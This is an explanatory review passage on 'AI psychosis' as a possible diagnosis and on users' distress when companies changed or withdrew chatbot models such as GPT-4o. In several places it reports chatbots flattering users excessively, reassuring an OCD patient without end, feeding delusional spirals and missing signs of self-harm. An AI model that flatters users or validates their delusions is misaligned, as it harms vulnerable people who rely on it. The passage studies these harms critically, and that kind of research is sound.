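"AI psychosis" is a popular label, but no official manual lists it as a disorder. Au Yeung and colleagues discuss whether it should become one. A diagnosis could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers a common definition, and help regulators track cases as they track the side effects of medicines. It might also put pressure on companies. Gaming disorder is a precedent, since adding it to the diagnostic manuals drew attention to problem gaming.

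Supporters can also argue that the condition looks different from other psychoses. The reported cases involve delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered speech. People may shift their social life to the chatbot rather than withdraw from all company. Some willingly let the chatbot make their decisions, whereas patients with classic delusions of control feel that an outside force is controlling them against their will.

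These differences are weaker evidence than they appear, because nobody has collected the cases systematically. A psychiatrist who sees a heavy chatbot user with hallucinations and disordered speech will probably diagnose a familiar illness and see no reason to publish, so published cases will tend to lack those symptoms. There are exceptions. Aquilina's patient, whose case was published as "AI-associated psychosis", heard voices and believed that her thoughts were being broadcast, and she turned out to have bipolar disorder.

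Doctors can also use existing diagnoses for these cases. They can record a chatbot as something that set off or prolonged an episode, as they would cannabis or a bereavement, and some short episodes already fit the category of acute and transient psychotic disorder. The name itself implies a cause that nobody has established. It may add to stigma, and it could draw attention away from other harms, such as a chatbot endlessly reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom instead of an illness.

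A new diagnosis could change the cases it is meant to describe. People who have read about AI psychosis may interpret their own experiences in those terms, and some may do so while talking to a chatbot. Philosophers call this a looping effect, and it would make later cases resemble the definition even if the definition were wrong.

For now, the case against a separate diagnosis is stronger, mainly because most of the benefits of a diagnosis are available without one. Au Yeung and colleagues propose that psychiatrists take a "technological history", much as they ask about alcohol and drugs. They would ask which chatbots a patient uses, at what hours and for how long, whether the patient thinks the chatbot is sentient, and what happens when they stop using it. If psychiatrists asked everyone with new psychosis, they would also record patients whose illness had nothing to do with a chatbot,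 whom published case reports leave out.

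## Users' reactions when a chatbot's model was changed

A psychiatrist treating a heavy chatbot user can't see how that person would have fared with a different chatbot. But when a company replaces a model, everyone using the old one gets a different chatbot, often overnight. This resembles an experiment because the users did not choose the change. People who choose to leave a warm chatbot for a cooler one probably differ from those who stay, but a forced switch affects both groups.

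When a chatbot's model changes, nobody assigns the new one at random, and almost everyone gets it at once, so no similar group keeps the old one for comparison. If users write more unhappy posts the following week, the reason may be the new model's behaviour, the loss of the old one, the lack of choice, or news coverage of a protest.

### The changes to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Users soon noticed the exaggerated flattery, and the company withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post dated 29 April, OpenAI said it had wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive. It had relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and users more control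 over how ChatGPT behaves. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the company also concluded that it should test for personality problems as it would for any safety risk.

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. It presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model. Protests began within hours, as Lai (2026) recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. One student told Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an optional older model.

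OpenAI also introduced a system that automatically sends some sensitive conversations, especially those involving emotional distress, to particular reasoning models. Some users complained that it interrupted established conversations and moved them away from the model they preferred. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February (Keeman and Keeman, 2026, *Empathy Is Not What Changed*), and users protested again.

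OpenAI withdrew a model in April because it flattered people too much, then restored a different one in August. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in the ChatGPT app, the restored model flattered people more than its replacement did. Different people may have complained each time.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) calls the August switch a natural experiment but studies only its first 48 hours. OpenAI kept changing GPT-5 without announcing it, so if users' mood had shifted over the following weeks, nobody could have told whether they were getting used to the new model or reacting to another change.

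### Thirty disruptions

Researchers who study a single event can't separate the effects of a change from the effects of everything else that happened that week. For *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered or ended something that people were using for companionship. They sorted the events by what changed.

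| Change | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | 11 | The companion app Soulmate closed |
| Limits on how much people could chat or keep | 7 | Chai showed only the last 14 days of a chat |
| Limits on what people could talk about | 5 | ChatGPT rerouted sensitive conversations |
| A new model behind the same chatbot | 4 | The sycophantic GPT-4o update |
| Loss of one way to reach the chatbot | 2 | SpicyChat left Apple's App Store |
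| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic role-play |

The August removal of GPT-4o counts as a withdrawal because users lost a model they could identify, even though ChatGPT remained available. Companies made 15 of the 30 changes for safety or regulatory reasons, 11 for commercial reasons and 5 as part of technical development (one change had two reasons).

Do and colleagues also rated each event yes or no on four measures of risk. In 22 events, the company removed or restricted something that the relationship depended on. In 20, it gave no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations. Nine events directly affected a vulnerable group, such as children.

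For 19 of the events, the researchers collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after. Software judged whether each one expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list measured the tone and intensity of language associated with grief. The researchers then fitted a model of this form to the daily figures:

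expected level = usual level + trend × day + movement in other forums + jump + change in trend × days since the event

The last two terms apply only once the change has happened. The "other forums", which discuss films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, stand in for the missing comparison group. If an election, for example, raised anxiety across Reddit, anxiety should rise in those forums too.

The table shows the estimated jump in the odds of each kind of expression. The last two columns each show how much larger the jump was for events with one of two risk factors. A dash means the estimate did not pass the researchers' statistical test.

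| Expression | Average event | Extra if the change cut off part of the relationship | Extra if the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

These are relative changes. If 2 per cent of comments (an invented figure) expressed anxiety before an average event, about 2.2 per cent would do so afterwards, or about two more in every thousand.

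The estimates are also imprecise. For suicidal thoughts in an average event, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 1 per cent to a rise of 25 per cent. Do and colleagues still count this as an increase because their test limits how often they get the direction of an effect wrong, and so allows some intervals to include zero. The additional 45.6 per cent is better supported because its interval, roughly 10 to 91 per cent, excludes zero.

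Grief-related language became more intense after an average event, though the interval for this estimate also includes zero. Its tone was more negative when the company gave no practical help, but more positive when the change cut off part of the relationship, perhaps because people who write farewells to a lost companion may use many affectionate words.

Much of the effect seems to have been brief. The extra loneliness after events without practical help shrank by about 3.8 per cent a day, and at that rate would have disappeared in ten or eleven days. People may have recovered, or the unhappiest users may have left the forum.

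A jump could also appear without anyone feeling worse. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 comments a day, of which the software flags 20 for anxiety. After an update, 100 people who rarely post arrive to complain, and the software flags 8 of their comments. The share rises from 2 to about 2.5 per cent, a larger rise than in an average event, even if those 100 people were just as anxious the week before. The software may also misclassify grief as suicidal language, because it was trained on posts from a forum for suicidal people, and someone mourning the "death" of a chatbot may use similar words without being suicidal.

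Do and colleagues included only changes that had visibly angered people, except where users lost their companion or all access to it. The average event they studied is therefore worse than the average update. They give no separate estimates for the changes to ChatGPT, so we can't tell from their figures how much distress the loss of GPT-4o caused. They also found no larger effect when a change affected a vulnerable group, but they relied on Reddit posts, and young children who lose a companion robot don't usually post there.

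### Grief, betrayal and the lack of a choice

Posts about GPT-4o illustrate users' distress when the model was changed. Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts made on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. More than half fitted none of Lai's ten categories.

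Many users attached to GPT-4o thought of it as an individual and would not accept GPT-5 as the same companion under a new name. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another regretted not having the chance to say goodbye. Others felt betrayed and, addressing Altman by his first name, called the decision cruel. The loss could also be practical. One user had built a creative business around the model and had no notice that it would be removed.

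People objected to having no choice as well as to losing a companion. Lai found that 52 per cent of posts using coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed" also contained language about rights or consent, compared with 15 per cent of posts that made little or no mention of lost choice. Only 31 posts used coercive words, and the link may partly reflect vocabulary, because someone who writes "forced" is already close to writing about consent. Expressions of grief were about equally common whether or not a post complained about choice. Losing a companion and having no choice may therefore be separate grievances, and a company could address one without resolving the other.

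Naito read 150 posts from the first two days and found expressions of attachment in 78 per cent of those in Japanese and 38 per cent of those in English. He attributes the difference to culture, particularly to how people in each country see themselves in relation to others. But more than 90 per cent of the posts came from X, and he did not adjust for age, sex or how people used the model, so the difference could also reflect who discusses chatbots on X in each language.

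*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Of these, 252 (about 17 per cent) were mainly about coping with model updates and loss. One member had applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for renewed access to GPT-4o. Others saved their conversations, or had the chatbot describe its own style so they could paste the description into its settings after an update.

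Some members felt their companion change even when the version stayed the same. One reported that the companion's personality seemed a little different after every absence. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report such drift in 22.22 per cent of discussions about models, which would be 56 of the 252 posts. But they give the same percentage for posts about preserving a companion, and the posts in that theme and four others already add up to 252. The figure for drift may be a mistake or may count some posts twice.

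These members could have noticed an unannounced update, a loss of stored memories, or ordinary random variation between conversations. Long conversations can also shift a model's behaviour, as the tests with scripted users showed. A user has no way to tell these causes apart, and may wonder what they did to cause the change.

### People who didn't post

Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had used a hashtag that called for GPT-4o's return. The companionship forum had about 27,000 members, while ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn. Most of those users presumably wanted help with everyday tasks, such as writing an email or finding a recipe. People who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the switch had little reason to post about it.

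Researchers also read the more striking posts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could retrieve only the forum's top-ranked posts, which had drawn attention from other members. On X, people write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or imitate posts that did well. But the posts may also leave out some grief, since many forum members hid their relationships from family and friends, and others like them may have grieved without telling anyone.

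The posts are good evidence that some people mourned a model, but they can't show what share of users did. A company could estimate that share by asking a random sample of users the same questions before and after a change. It could also give the new model to randomly chosen users first, as suggested earlier for psychosis, and compare them with users who still have the old one. All these studies lack such a comparison group.

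### Whether the personality really changed

Keeman and Keeman tested the common complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 emotional conversations of ten user messages each, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, and ran each conversation five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

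| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were no larger than chance could produce. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice that it should have left to a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis recognition in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, however, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

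Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's responses varied more, so a few were unusually moving and people remembered those. Their own figures give this little support, since GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either. They argue that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is plausible but leaves their explanation untested.

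The finding about empathy is also weaker than it sounds. The models all scored close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to show. No human checked the AI judge's scores, and the first author founded the company that owns the scoring system. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini through the API and told it to be warm and supportive, whereas the August protesters had used GPT-5 in ChatGPT.

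Even a perfect test of empathy might not measure what people were mourning. The protesters also complained that GPT-5 was less creative and more argumentative, and members of the forum missed a familiar voice and a shared history. Some may have missed the flattery, since people in experiments tended to prefer an agreeable chatbot. Researchers could separate these possibilities by letting attached users talk to both models unlabelled, with the same stored memories and personal instructions. If users could not tell which was GPT-4o, they were probably mourning its name and the lack of a choice more than its behaviour. If they could tell, researchers could change the newer model's tone, tendency to agree and caution one at a time to find out which one the users had recognised.

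### Correcting a model that people depend on

A sudden update is an extreme case of unpredictable change in a chatbot's tone or persona. But a company can't remove a harmful trait without changing the chatbot, and that trait may be part of what some users love about it. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and some young people found losing access very distressing.

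One argument for keeping a model unchanged is that users can lose something that helps them. Some #keep4o posters wrote that the model had calmed them when they were depressed. Of the posts in the companionship forum, 25.4 per cent reported a clear net benefit from an AI companion and 3.0 per cent a net harm, although people who came to regret such a relationship may have left the forum. Adults can also reasonably object when a company ends something important to them without asking. If a change meant to make users safer leads to more suicidal thoughts, even for a week, the company has to weigh that harm against the benefits.

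The argument for correction is that a person's attachment to a model doesn't show that the model is good for them. GPT-4o wrote most of the replies in the logs of people who reported delusional spirals. If it also misses signs of self-harm, as it did in Keeman and Keeman's test, a user in crisis will have difficulty noticing. Restoring the model only for those who ask may concentrate the danger, because the people most attached to it probably also rely on it most when they are unwell.

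The case for correcting a model is stronger when there is good evidence that it endangers people, because the distress researchers have measured after a change seems mostly to fade, while a suicide or psychotic episode may do lasting damage. The evidence for this judgement is incomplete, since Do and colleagues followed the forums for only two weeks.

Timing also affects how users react. OpenAI withdrew the April update after only a few days, so few people can have become attached to its personality. By August, some users had been using GPT-4o for many months. Naito argues that as users grow more attached to a model, a company or regulator has less time to change it without a backlash, which is a reason to look for such faults before release.

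There is less evidence on how to soften a change. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended, especially if they were more attached to it. In their own Reddit analysis, Do and colleagues found no clear immediate benefit from explaining a change in advance, but depression rose faster over the following days when there had been no advance explanation. Loneliness rose less when companies offered practical help, though such companies may also handle changes better in other ways.

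Continued access to the old model is one form of help that Do and colleagues count. It suits a change made to save money, but if the old model is dangerous, it leaves the most attached users exposed to harm. The company could instead give them notice, a copy of their conversations and details of where to find support. It might also be able to keep more of the old model's manner than it thinks. In the experiment with imagined quarrels, people welcomed a friendly reply that criticised them nearly as much as one that flattered them, so a new model could stop endorsing users' worst ideas and still sound much like the old one.
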